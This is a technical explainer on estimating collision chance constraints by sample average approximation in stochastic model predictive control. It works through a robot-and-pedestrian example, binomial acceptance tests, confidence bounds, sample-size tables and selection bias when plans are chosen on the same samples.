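# Sample average approximation of chance constraints in stochastic model predictive control: how many trajectory samples are needed and what the estimator misses

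## Chance constraints, replanning and the sample average estimate

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, is a way of steering a machine in which a computer plans a few seconds ahead, executes only the first part of the plan, and then plans again from the new state. Stochastic MPC is the variant for settings where the computer has only a probability distribution over what happens next, for example when a delivery robot moves among pedestrians or an aircraft flies through turbulence. In such settings designers usually can't guarantee that every possible collision will be avoided, so they require the probability of a collision to stay at or below a small fixed number, the risk limit η. A requirement of this form is called a chance constraint.

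That probability can rarely be computed exactly, so sample average approximation (SAA) estimates it from samples. The computer draws N possible futures from a prediction model and calculates the fraction in which the plan would hit something. Much of the method's appeal in robotics is that the prediction model only has to generate futures. Whoever picks η and N has to know how far the estimate can be from the true probability.

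### The control cycle

In this example, a robot has to cross a footpath while a pedestrian walks along it. The pedestrian may keep walking, slow down, stop to look at a phone, or turn back. The robot plans 4 seconds ahead in 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, and its designer has set η = 0.05 and N = 100.

Each control cycle begins with a measurement of where the robot and the pedestrian are. The prediction model uses that measurement to generate 100 possible walks for the next 4 seconds. An optimiser then searches for a robot trajectory that reaches the far side quickly while colliding with the pedestrian in few enough of the 100 walks. The robot drives the first 0.1 seconds of that trajectory, and the next cycle starts with a new measurement and 100 new walks. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) describes a planner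 that applies only the first control, then shifts the remaining sequence by one step and uses it as the starting guess for the next cycle.

Robots among moving obstacles have little alternative to replanning repeatedly. In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) survey 138 works and treat continuous adaptation as a basic requirement, with MPC as one of five families of methods. In principle, a computer could instead work out a complete policy, meaning a rule for how to react to every later observation. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) argue against this in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, because the computation is enormous and the map may soon change anyway. They plan a single trajectory and recompute it every few seconds.

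Replanning gives some protection by itself, since the robot can correct its plan after a pedestrian does something unexpected. But most MPC uses a deterministic forecast, and *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting behaviour as brittle and short-sighted when the world is random. If the forecast assumes that the pedestrian keeps a constant speed, the robot will plan to pass half a metre behind them and won't account for a stop until it happens. A chance constraint makes the planner account for other possible pedestrian motions every time it replans.

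η limits the collision risk of the current plan as if the robot would drive all 4 seconds of it without replanning. The robot drives only the first 0.1 seconds before it gets a new plan with a new allowance of 0.05, so η is not the collision risk of the whole crossing.

### The constraint and its integral

Write x for the plan and δ for one joint movement of all the obstacles over the whole horizon. A constraint function g(x, δ) comes out positive when plan x breaks the constraint in future δ, and zero or negative when it does not. The planner's problem, in the form Brudermüller and colleagues give it, is then:

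minimise J(x) subject to P( g(x, δ) > 0 ) ≤ η

where J is a cost such as travel time. The probability on the left is the violation probability of the plan. It is a probability under the prediction model, which may differ from the frequency with which real pedestrians would get hit.

Setting η to zero would be similar to robust optimisation, which requires safety in every possible future. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, note that the set of all possible futures is often unavailable, or so large that this requirement becomes too conservative. A Gaussian prediction is the extreme case, because it assigns a positive probability to the pedestrian being at any spot on the footpath, so no crossing meets the requirement.

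To compute the violation probability one would have to integrate the density of δ over all futures in which the plan fails:

P( g(x, δ) > 0 ) = ∫ 1{ g(x, δ) > 0 } · p(δ) dδ

The symbol 1{ } equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. For one pedestrian with two coordinates at each of 40 steps, δ has 80 dimensions, so a grid with only ten values per coordinate would have 10⁸⁰ cells. The region of integration, all walks that touch this particular robot trajectory somewhere, also has no simple shape. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review of the field by Geng and Xie (2019), points out that multivariate integration of this kind is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general algorithm.

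A well-known exception is a single linear inequality with Gaussian uncertainty, for which the chance constraint reduces to a formula. With η = 0.05, the expected clearance must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.3 metres requires an expected clearance of 0.49 metres. Geng and Xie suspect that this may be the only case that is easy to solve. The exception does not cover the robot on the footpath, because the pedestrian occupies a disc rather than a half-plane, the constraint must hold jointly over 40 steps, and the distribution has two peaks, one for "keeps walking" and one for "stops".

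Checking one future is still easy, because a computer needs only 40 distance calculations to find out whether a specific walk and a specific plan collide. The sample average is computed entirely from such checks.

### Building the estimate

Suppose the robot and the pedestrian collide when their centres come within r = 0.6 metres of each other. Computing the estimate for a plan x then takes five operations.

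1. Draw N trajectory samples δ₁, …, δ_N from the prediction model, independently of one another. Each sample contains the movements of all obstacles over all 40 steps.
2. For each sample, move the robot along its plan and the obstacles along theirs, and compute r minus the distance for every step t and every obstacle j.
3. Keep only the worst of these values: g(x, δᵢ) = max over t and j of ( r − ‖xₜ − δᵢ,ₜ,ⱼ‖ ).
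4. Give the sample a mark mᵢ = 1 if that worst value is positive, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise.
5. Average the marks: p̂(x) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N.

Four of the hundred samples might look like this:

| Sample | Steps in collision | Closest approach | Worst value g | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.40 m | −0.80 m | 0 |
| 2 | 21, 22, 23 | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0.62 m | −0.02 m | 0 |
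| 4 | 30 | 0.58 m | 0.02 m | 1 |

If four of the hundred samples are marked 1, the estimate is 4/100 = 0.04. The simplest rule compares this estimate directly with η, which allows at most k = ηN = 5 collisions, so the plan passes. A careful designer will choose a smaller k, depending on N, to be more confident that the plan satisfies the chance constraint.

Sample 2 collides at three steps but counts once, because the chance constraint concerns whether a collision happens at all. If each of the four colliding samples overlapped for three steps, counting every colliding step would give 12/100 = 0.12. This estimates the expected number of colliding steps per future, which can exceed 1, and using it would have led to this plan being rejected. The table also shows that the marks do not record how near a miss was or how deep a collision was. Sample 3 misses by 2 centimetres and counts the same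 as a walk on the other side of the street, and the graze in sample 4 counts the same as the deep overlap in sample 2.

Taking the maximum of many constraints is a standard way to combine them into one. Pagnoncelli, Ahmed and Shapiro (2008) do this in *Computational study of a chance constrained portfolio selection problem* and note that the maximum is convex if the original constraints are. Geng and Xie add that it can destroy other useful structure. For trajectories, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, take the worst value over continuous time as well as over obstacles. A program that checks only every 0.1 seconds approximates this. If a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 3 metres per second, they move 0.3 metres closer between checks, so the program can miss a brief graze.

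### Joint and pointwise risk

The estimate above is for a joint chance constraint, which limits the risk over the whole horizon and all obstacles together. Many planners use pointwise constraints, which limit the risk at each time step separately and can differ greatly from a joint constraint.

Suppose the robot's plan carries a 1% collision risk at each of its 40 steps. The joint risk, which is the probability of at least one collision over the whole plan, depends on how the collisions are spread across possible futures. If the pedestrian falls in alongside the robot and stays in contact with it throughout in 1% of futures, and no other future contains a collision, the joint risk is 1%. If the 40 collisions are independent events, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If no future contains more than one collision, the risks add up to 40%. The joint risk can't be higher than this, because the probability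 that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality).

Planners that start from pointwise risks have to make one of these assumptions. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) explains that an additive approach amounts to treating collisions at different points as mutually exclusive, while a multiplicative approach treats them as independent. Neither assumption fits a pedestrian well, because someone who stands in the robot's way at 2.0 seconds is very likely still there at 2.1 seconds. The true risk is therefore usually much nearer to the 1% end.

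A finer time grid makes things worse, as the same example shows when the planner checks more instants within the same 4 seconds:

| Steps, each with 1% risk | Same futures cause every hit | Steps independent | Boole's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 80 | 1% | 55% | 80% |
| 160 | 1% | 80% | 160% |

The robot and the pedestrian are the same in every row. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) reports the same widening gap between Boole's bound and the true probability as the discretisation gets denser, and warns that trajectory optimisers using the bound may reject feasible configurations. Janson and colleagues found that both approximations can be off by many multiples even in simple examples. A sample average that takes the maximum over instants within each sampled walk avoids this defect, because checking more instants can only reveal collisions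 that occur in those walks.

Setting η to 5% at each step does not by itself limit the plan's risk to 5%. Over 40 steps, the joint risk under independence could reach 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Lew and colleagues make this objection to pointwise constraints in general. De Groot and colleagues note the same problem with limits set per obstacle, where five pedestrians at 5% each can add up to a 23% chance of hitting somebody.

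The cautious alternative is to split the 5% allowance evenly across the 40 steps, giving each 0.05/40 = 0.125%. By Boole's inequality, this keeps the joint risk within 5%. But if the same futures cause the collisions at every step, it limits the joint risk to 0.125%, which is forty times stricter than required. De Groot and colleagues report that overestimating risk in a crowd can make the planning problem infeasible, and the robot may freeze. Some planners reduce this problem by giving more of the allowance to the steps that need it, as the p-Chekov planner does in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*.

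Boole's inequality remains in use because separate constraints are easier to handle mathematically. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), for instance, uses it to derive an outer approximation of its joint constraints. Pointwise limits also remain in use, as in the 2026 planner of Serfling and colleagues, which bounds the probability of hitting any obstacle at each time step. Its threshold therefore limits a different risk from a whole-horizon η of the same size. Comparing two planners' risk limits requires first checking whether each applies per time step or over the whole horizon.

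### Correlation over time and between obstacles

Sampling solves this problem only if each sample is a whole trajectory. Suppose the prediction model supplied only a separate distribution of positions for each step, and the software drew the pedestrian's position independently at each one. The sampled pedestrian would then jump about from one tenth of a second to the next. With a 1% collision risk at each step, the fraction of samples containing a collision would approach about 33%, regardless of how positions are correlated in real walks. If the same futures caused the collisions at every step, sampling whole trajectories would give 1%. The samples must be independent of each other, but the positions within each sample should follow the model's joint distribution across steps.

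The same reasoning applies across obstacles, but methods follow it less strictly there. Lyons, Calliess and Hanebeck (2018), in *Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Systems*, draw a starting state and a full sequence of disturbances for each vehicle and run them through its motion model. This preserves the correlation over time within each trajectory, but they assume the vehicles are independent and sample each one separately. Serfling and colleagues likewise assume that obstacles are independent given the predictor's output, and multiply their probabilities.

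Sampling each person's trajectory separately loses the correlation between them. Suppose two friends are walking side by side, and each steps into the robot's path in 4% of futures. If they always do so together, the joint risk is 4% and the plan meets the 5% limit. With separate sampling, the estimate converges to 1 − 0.96², about 7.8%, and the plan fails. Even a million samples wouldn't correct this error, because they only bring the estimate closer to 7.8%.

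Separate draws can also make a plan look safer than it is. Lew and colleagues warn that simplifications that neglect correlation can understate the true risk. In this example, if the friends take care never to step out at the same time, the true risk is 8%, but separate draws still give 7.8%. The error in this direction stays small when the risk limit is small. If independent obstacles would produce a joint risk of exactly 5%, their individual risks add up to at most −ln(0.95), or 5.13%, and by Boole's inequality the true risk cannot exceed that sum, however the obstacles are correlated. So for one given plan, separate sampling mostly slows the robot rather than making it less safe. This holds only if the distribution of each obstacle's trajectories is correct on its own. A model that ignores how one pedestrian swerves around another gets those distributions wrong too, so the 5.13% bound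 no longer applies.

### Where the method came from

Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) introduced the name for a method of planning over time under uncertainty and gave an industrial example, though Geng and Xie trace the first such program to a 1958 paper. Early work looked for special cases in which the problem could be restated without randomness. Charnes and Cooper's *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) studied conditions under which a problem that permits violations up to a set probability becomes an ordinary deterministic one. Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) introduced joint constraints.

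Pagnoncelli and colleagues remarked in 2008 that the general problem had seen little progress until recently, although chance constraints were almost fifty years old, and that simulation was sometimes the only way to check whether a candidate solution was feasible. Replacing the true distribution with a random sample was by then well established for problems that minimise an expected cost. Luedtke and Ahmed extended the method to chance constraints in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007). They showed that requiring a lower violation rate in the sample than the true problem allows can yield, with high probability, solutions that are feasible for the true problem.

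Control engineers had independently developed much the same method. Lars Blackmore's MIT report, *A Probabilistic Particle Control Approach to Optimal, Robust Predictive Control* (2006), introduced what became known as particle control, and *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) developed it in full. Each particle is a sampled future of the vehicle, which may be off course because of turbulence, poor localisation or failing brakes. Each particle i gets a binary variable zᵢ. Setting zᵢ = 0 forces the particle to avoid every obstacle at every time step, while zᵢ = 1 releases it from all constraints. The average of the zᵢ must not exceed the risk limit. This is the same one-mark-per-trajectory count as in the footpath example, written so that a mixed-integer linear programming solver can choose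 the plan and the marks together. The computing time grows with the number of particles.

The first test simulated a Boeing 747 changing altitude in heavy turbulence. The aircraft had to stay inside a flight envelope with a failure probability of at most 0.1. In a typical solution with 100 particles, exactly ten left the envelope, the most the constraint allowed, because this saved fuel.

### Convergence, and what it leaves open

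The law of large numbers justifies the count. For a fixed plan x, the estimate p̂(x) converges to the violation probability with probability one as N grows, provided the samples are independent draws from the prediction model. The theorem requires almost nothing else, so the distribution can have several peaks, the robot's dynamics can be nonlinear, and the obstacles can have any shape.

Pagnoncelli and colleagues also prove that the largest error of the estimate over a closed and bounded set of plans goes to zero, provided that futures in which a plan exactly touches the boundary of the constraint have probability zero. This stronger result matters because an optimiser compares many plans. The objective value of the best plan on the samples then converges to the true optimum if there are also plans arbitrarily close to the optimal one whose risk is strictly below the limit. They explain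 this condition with a degenerate case. If the only feasible plan has a risk exactly at the limit, even the smallest sampling error can leave the planner with no plan. On the footpath, with N = 100 and k = 5, a plan whose true risk is exactly 5% is rejected in about 38% of draws because more than 5 samples violate the constraint.

The law of large numbers does not specify how many samples are needed for an acceptable error, so it cannot justify using 100. It also does not specify whether the estimate will be too high or too low. A plan with a true collision risk of 8% collides in five or fewer of 100 samples about 18% of the time, and the robot would then execute it as if it met the 5% limit.

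Blackmore and colleagues measured this for optimised plans. For each number of particles, they generated 40 plans for the 747 and estimated each plan's true failure probability with a million new simulations. With 200 particles and a limit of 0.1, the true probability averaged 0.1073 with a standard deviation of 0.0191. They call the approximation close, which is fair for the average, but a plan one standard deviation above the average fails with probability 0.126, about a quarter more than the limit allows. The average is above 0.1 partly because the optimiser chose each plan using the same particles that were used to check it against the limit.

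Brudermüller and colleagues account for the sampling error by lowering the allowed count k below ηN. The size of the reduction depends on N and on how often the designer is willing to accept a bad plan. For a plan fixed before sampling, the binomial distribution gives the exact reduction.

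## How many samples a fixed plan needs

A plan counts as fixed here if the samples that test it played no part in choosing it. An emergency stop that an engineer programmed in advance is fixed. A plan that an optimiser found with one set of samples is also fixed if it is then checked with a fresh set, which Brudermüller and colleagues call a-posteriori validation. If the optimiser chose the plan by counting collisions in the same samples that test it, the plan isn't fixed, and the error rates below are too low for it.

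### The count is binomial

Take a fixed plan with violation probability p. Each trajectory sample then works like a toss of a biased coin that shows "collision" with probability p. The tosses are independent, so the number of collisions S among N samples follows the binomial distribution:

P(S = s) = (N choose s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˢ

This formula contains only N and p, so the number of pedestrians, the length of the horizon and the shape of the robot affect the number of samples needed only through p. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, likewise note that their bounds for robot controllers depend on the number of simulated runs and the chosen error rate but not on the complexity of the robot. For the same p, a plan through a crowd of fifty needs no more samples than a plan past one person, although each sample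 takes longer to compute.

The typical error of the estimate follows in two steps. A single mark is 0 or 1, so its square equals itself and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent marks divides the variance by N, so the standard error of p̂ is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

For a plan with a true risk of p = 0.05 and N = 100 samples, the standard deviation of the estimated risk is 0.022. The estimate falls between 3% and 7% about three times in four.

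For small risks the relative error is more informative, because an error of 0.02 is tolerable at a risk of 0.5 and useless at a risk of 0.01. Dividing the standard error by p gives √( (1 − p) / (pN) ), which is 44% for the robot's 100 samples. Solving for N shows what a relative error of 10% costs:

| True risk p | Samples for a 10% relative error | Expected collisions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,900 | 95 |
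| 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 99.9 |

As the right-hand column shows, precision depends on the number of collisions in the sample, and getting within 10% takes roughly a hundred of them. Estimating a risk ten times smaller to the same precision therefore takes ten times as many samples, unless the designer uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous futures more frequent in the sample and corrects the estimate for it. Halving the relative error always takes four times as many samples.

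### Measuring the risk

Measuring a plan's risk and testing whether it is below a limit need different numbers of samples. A designer may want to measure the risk, for instance to compare two routes or to report a figure to a regulator. The robot on the footpath has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether the risk is below 5%, and the decision is the same at 1% as at 2%.

For measuring, many people reach for Hoeffding's inequality, which in its form for 0-or-1 marks also goes by the name of the Okamoto bound. It limits the probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more to e^(−2Nε²), and the same limit holds for an estimate that is too low. Giving half of the permitted error probability β to each side and solving for N yields

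N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

The formula requires 18,445 samples for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives this figure and compares it with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that needs at most 9,701 samples for the same precision. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event in a random system by simulating the system many times, so its statistical problem is the same as the robot's.

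The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial formula. Suppose 4 of 100 samples collide, as in the earlier example. The upper end of the interval is the risk at which 4 or fewer collisions would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the risk at which 4 or more would have that probability. The interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 4% plus or minus 13.6 percentage points. Since risk can't be negative, this tells the designer only that the risk is below 17.6%.

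Hoeffding's interval is so wide here because it ignores how small the risk is. It has to hold even for a risk of one half, where the variance of a mark is 0.25. At a risk of 5% the variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth of that. The 9,701 samples for the exact interval are also a worst case. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) showed that this worst case occurs when half of the samples collide. If about 5% collide, a little over 1,900 samples are enough for an exact interval of plus or minus 0.01.

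A designer who doesn't know the risk in advance can't simply count on that saving. Budde and colleagues suggest allocating part of the permitted error probability to a rough first interval for the risk, then calculating how many more samples are needed from the least favourable risk in that interval.

Hoeffding's inequality has a short formula, but there is little other reason to prefer it for this task. Budde and colleagues reported that the exact interval needed fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality in every experiment, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. Yet of eight model-checking tools that Budde and colleagues examined for a fixed number of samples, five used a method whose stated confidence is correct, and three of those five used Hoeffding's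 inequality.

The other three tools relied on normal approximations. The textbook version takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with p̂ in place of the unknown p. It fails badly for safe plans. A plan with a true risk of 1% produces no collisions in 100 samples about 37% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true risk at least that often.

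### Testing against the limit

The test should rarely accept a plan whose true risk exceeds η. Let the computer accept a plan when at most k of its N samples collide. For a plan with risk p, the probability of acceptance is the sum of the binomial probabilities up to k:

C(k; N, p) = P(S = 0) + P(S = 1) + … + P(S = k)

This sum falls as p rises, because a riskier plan is less likely to show few collisions. Among all plans that break the limit, those only just above η therefore have the best chance of slipping through, and that chance is never more than C(k; N, η). If this one number is at most β, the test wrongly accepts any given bad plan with probability at most β. The designer wants to reject as few good plans as possible, so the best choice is

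k = the largest whole number with C(k; N, η) ≤ β

Brudermüller and colleagues use exactly this rule in their planner. For the robot, with N = 100, η = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the sums are:

| Allowed count k | Probability that a plan with a risk of exactly 5% passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 11.8% |
| 3 | 25.8% |
| 4 | 43.6% |
| 5 | 61.6% |

The largest k that stays within 5% is 1, so the plan with four collisions now fails by a wide margin, although it passed the simple comparison of 0.04 with 0.05.

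Another way to run the same test is to calculate an upper bound on the risk and compare it with η. Vincent and colleagues define the bound as the largest risk at which the probability of seeing the observed number of collisions or fewer is at least β. This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, and they note that no method without extra randomisation can improve on it. In 100 samples, the bound is 4.7% with 1 collision, 6.2% with 2 and 8.9% with 4, so the cut-off again falls between one and two collisions. The bound is more useful than a pass or fail result for judging how far a rejected plan was from acceptance.

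Vincent and colleagues checked their bound on a simulated four-legged robot. They kept the controller fixed, simulated 1,000 separate batches of 100 runs, and calculated an 80% confidence bound from each. The bound fell below the true failure probability in some batches, but in no more than the 20% allowed at that confidence level.

The test can also use distances instead of marks. It sorts the 100 worst values g from the constraint function and accepts the plan if the second largest is zero or negative, which is the same as allowing one collision. The sorted list also gives a margin. If the second largest value is −0.10 metres, we have 95% confidence that the plan keeps the robot at least 10 centimetres beyond the collision distance from the pedestrian in 95% of futures. Statisticians call such a value a tolerance limit, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026)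 traces the method to a 1941 paper by Wilks.

### Why the simple comparison gives about 50% confidence

The simple comparison, in the last row of that table, accepts a plan exactly at the limit 62% of the time. Brudermüller and colleagues give the general result as a confidence of about 50%, because a plan at the limit collides in ηN samples on average and the binomial distribution has about half of its probability on either side of its average. The acceptance rate is higher at N = 100 because a count of exactly 5 has a probability of 18% and the rule treats it as a pass. The rate falls to 54% with 1,000 samples and 51% with 10,000.

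So a larger sample does not raise the confidence of the simple comparison, which stays near 50%, but it does help the comparison reject plans that are clearly over the limit. A plan with a risk of 6% passes 44% of the time with 100 samples and about 10% of the time with 1,000. The 50% is a worst case for plans barely above η. If N is large, a designer who would accept a risk of 5.1% has less to fear from the simple comparison than the 50% suggests.

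Brudermüller and colleagues also compared the two rules on a simulated robot that replans as it moves among four or five moving obstacles. They set η = 0.2 and 99% confidence, and ran 1,000 trials in each environment for every sample size. With few samples, only the robot using the reduced count reached the goal often and rarely collided. With larger N, the simple comparison did as well. These trials show that the reduced count helps in practice, but they do not test the binomial error rates, because the planner optimised its plans on the same samples.

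### Good plans that fail

A strict test rejects many plans that satisfy the limit. With the robot's 100 samples and at most 1 collision allowed, a plan with a true risk of 2% passes only 40% of the time, although its risk is well within the limit. The next table gives the chance of passing for several true risks. The last column is for 1,000 samples, where the rule allows 38 collisions.

| True risk | N = 100, k = 5 (simple comparison) | N = 100, k = 1 | N = 1,000, k = 38 |
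|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 74% | over 99% |
| 2% | 98% | 40% | over 99% |
| 3% | 92% | 19% | 94% |
| 5% | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| 8% | 18% | under 1% | under 1% |

Both columns for the stricter rule give the same protection against a plan at the limit. The extra 900 samples only help the robot recognise good plans. For a fixed plan and a correct prediction model, 100 samples are enough for safety, because the allowed count already adjusts for the small sample. But with 100 samples the robot rejects more good crossings, and loses time waiting or taking a longer way round.

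The number of samples needed depends on how close to the risk limit the designer wants the robot to operate. A robot that has to be nearly sure of recognising that a plan with a 4% risk meets a 5% limit needs far more samples than one whose plans mostly have a risk near 1%. With more samples, the fraction allowed to collide can be closer to the limit. For a limit of 10%, the rule used by Brudermüller and colleagues permits 4% of the samples to collide when N = 100 and 8.4% when N = 1,000.

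Because k has to be a whole number, the chance of passing rises in jumps as N grows and falls between them. With 92 samples the rule allows no collisions, and a plan with a 2% chance of collision passes 16% of the time. With 93 samples it allows one, and the same plan passes 44% of the time. The chance then falls to 40% at 100 samples and 29% at 123, until the 124th sample raises the allowed count to 2 and the chance to 55%.

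Between these jumps the test is stricter than the designer asked for. At N = 100 the false acceptance rate at the limit is 3.7% instead of the permitted 5%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* describes this conservatism as a major limitation of Wilks' method. A designer can avoid most of it without drawing more samples by choosing an N at which k has just gone up. For example, a designer who can draw up to 100 samples and wants 95% confidence would do better to draw 93.

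### The smallest sample that can certify anything

If N is very small, even a perfect record proves little. A plan with a risk of exactly η gets through N samples without a collision with probability (1 − η)ᴺ. For the test to accept anything, this has to be at most β, so

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − η)

At 95% confidence, this requires 59 samples for η = 0.05, 299 for η = 0.01 and 2,995 for η = 0.001. With 58 samples and a limit of 5%, the test must reject every plan, even one with no violations in any sample. The required number is about 3/η, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − η) is close to −η for small η.

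Nuclear engineers use the same numbers. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced Wilks' formula to the field in the early 1990s. Each sample there may be one run of a slow reactor simulation. The paper's table of sample sizes includes 59 and 299, as well as 459 for a limit of 1% at 99% confidence.

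Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more samples at any risk limit, for example 459 instead of 299. Lowering the risk limit η by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. A designer with a fixed computing budget can therefore raise the confidence to 99% much more easily than meet a demanding risk limit.

Hoeffding's inequality does much worse at testing than at measuring. Its one-sided form requires at least ln(1/β) / (2η²) samples before a plan without any collision can pass. That is 600 samples for η = 0.05, 14,979 for η = 0.01 and about 1.5 million for η = 0.001. These are roughly 10 to 500 times the exact numbers, because η is squared in the denominator. At a limit of 1%, 299 collision-free samples can certify a plan, but someone who calculates the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality may conclude that real-time testing is hopeless.

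With the smallest sample, the zero-collision test rejects many good plans. A plan with half the permitted risk passes only 22% of the time, and a plan with a tenth of the permitted risk passes only 74% of the time. The smallest sample therefore suits a robot whose usual plans stay far from everybody, or a fallback manoeuvre that should have almost no risk.

### Stopping early

A controller that draws samples one at a time can stop early to reject a plan without changing any decision. If the test allows at most one collision in 100 samples, the plan fails at the second collision, and the computer can skip the remaining samples. For a plan with a 20% risk of collision, this takes ten samples on average.

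Stopping early to accept a plan, however, raises the chance of wrongly accepting it. Suppose the computer accepts a plan after 59 samples if none collides, and otherwise continues to 93 samples and accepts if only one collides. Each test by itself wrongly accepts a plan with a 5% collision probability at most 5% of the time. But two chances to pass raise the probability of accepting such a plan to 7.5%. A third chance at 124 samples, with two collisions allowed, raises it to 9.3%.

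Budde and colleagues warn that the same fault occurs in measurement. Several tools recalculate the confidence interval after every sample and stop once it is narrow enough. Because the estimate and the width of its interval are correlated, these tools tend to stop when the estimate is misleading. Even the exact interval loses its guarantee when used this way. Only two of the ten tools they examined for this setting had a sound stopping rule, and both used Hoeffding's inequality to fix the number of samples in advance.

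The sequential probability ratio test can decide early whether a plan's risk is below the limit η. After each sample, it compares how likely the collisions so far would be under a risk somewhat below η and under one somewhat above it, and it stops when the ratio crosses a preset upper or lower threshold. The designer must accept an indifference region between these two risks, where the test may give either answer. The test decides quickly when a plan's risk is far from η and takes longest when it is close. This makes the duration of a control cycle hard to predict, so a fixed N is often more practical for a robot.

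### Choosing N

The table below lists the sample sizes for 95% confidence. Each entry for a test is the smallest N that permits the given allowed count, so no samples are wasted between jumps in that count. The last column gives the approximate chance that a plan with half the permitted risk passes, which is nearly the same for all three limits.

| Purpose | η = 0.05 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 | A plan at η/2 passes |
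|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with k = 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 22% |
| Test with k = 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 32% |
| Test with k = 4 | 181 | 913 | 9,151 | 52% |
| Test with k = 8 | 286 | 1,441 | 14,432 | 70% |
| Test with k = 20 | 577 | 2,902 | 29,058 | 94% |
| Measure a risk of size η with a 10% relative error | 1,900 | 9,900 | 99,900 | – |

A designer can also use the table to choose a test for a given number of samples. If the robot can draw 300 samples per cycle and the limit is 5%, the designer should use 286 and allow up to 8 collisions. The robot will then accept a plan with a 2.5% collision probability about 70% of the time. If the limit is 1%, the only test possible with 300 samples allows no collisions, and the robot will reject most plans whose collision probability is even half the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, 300 samples are too few for any test, and the designer has to find more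 computing power, relax the limit or use a different sampling method.

For a number of samples that isn't in the table, k can be found by calculating the binomial sum C(k; N, η) with any statistics library and increasing k until the sum exceeds β. The calculation depends only on N, η and β, so it can run once before the robot starts.

### What the 95% refers to

The confidence 1 − β, here 95%, describes the test. If a plan breaks the limit, the test will reject it in at least 95% of possible draws of the samples. The probability that an accepted plan is safe is a different quantity, because it also depends on which plans are tested. People often confuse the two, and the usual wording makes the mistake easy. Brudermüller and colleagues, for instance, write that a plan which passes validation satisfies the chance constraint "with confidence" 1 − β, which is correct only in the technical sense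 of "confidence".

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 fixed plans to the robot's test with N = 100 and k = 1, each with fresh samples. Of these, 900 have a true risk of 6% and 100 have a true risk of 2%. The test passes 1.5% of the bad plans, about 14, and 40% of the good ones, about 40. Roughly a quarter of the accepted plans therefore break the limit, even though the test rejected more than 98% of the bad plans, a higher rate than its stated confidence. This share depends on the mix of plans submitted. It would be 100% if all 1,000 plans had a risk of 6%, with about 15 accepted, and zero if they all had a risk of 2%.

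A designer can't state the probability that an accepted plan is safe without knowing how often the planner proposes plans of each risk, and the samples don't contain that information. Minimising travel time tends to favour plans near or beyond the risk limit, since shorter routes usually pass closer to people.

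## Correcting for a plan chosen on the same samples

The binomial test assumes that the plan was chosen without using the samples. Most sampling planners break this assumption in every control cycle. They draw one set of trajectory samples, compare hundreds of candidate plans on it, and execute a fast one whose collision count is low enough. A plan can have a low count because it is safe or because the draw happened to contain few of the trajectories it would collide with, and the planner can't tell which from the count alone. This selection bias makes the chosen plan's count too low, on average, for its true risk.

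### How large the bias can get

Suppose a planner compares candidates that all have a true risk of 6%, just above the limit of 5%. Suppose also that a collision of one candidate in a given sample says nothing about whether another candidate collides in it. With N = 100 and k = 1, the test wrongly accepts any particular candidate 1.5% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is much higher:

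| Candidates, each with a 6% risk | Average of the lowest count in 100 samples | At least one passes with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 99.8% |

With 400 candidates, the plan that looks safest has an estimated risk of about 0.4%. On 100 new samples, it would collide about six times, like every other candidate.

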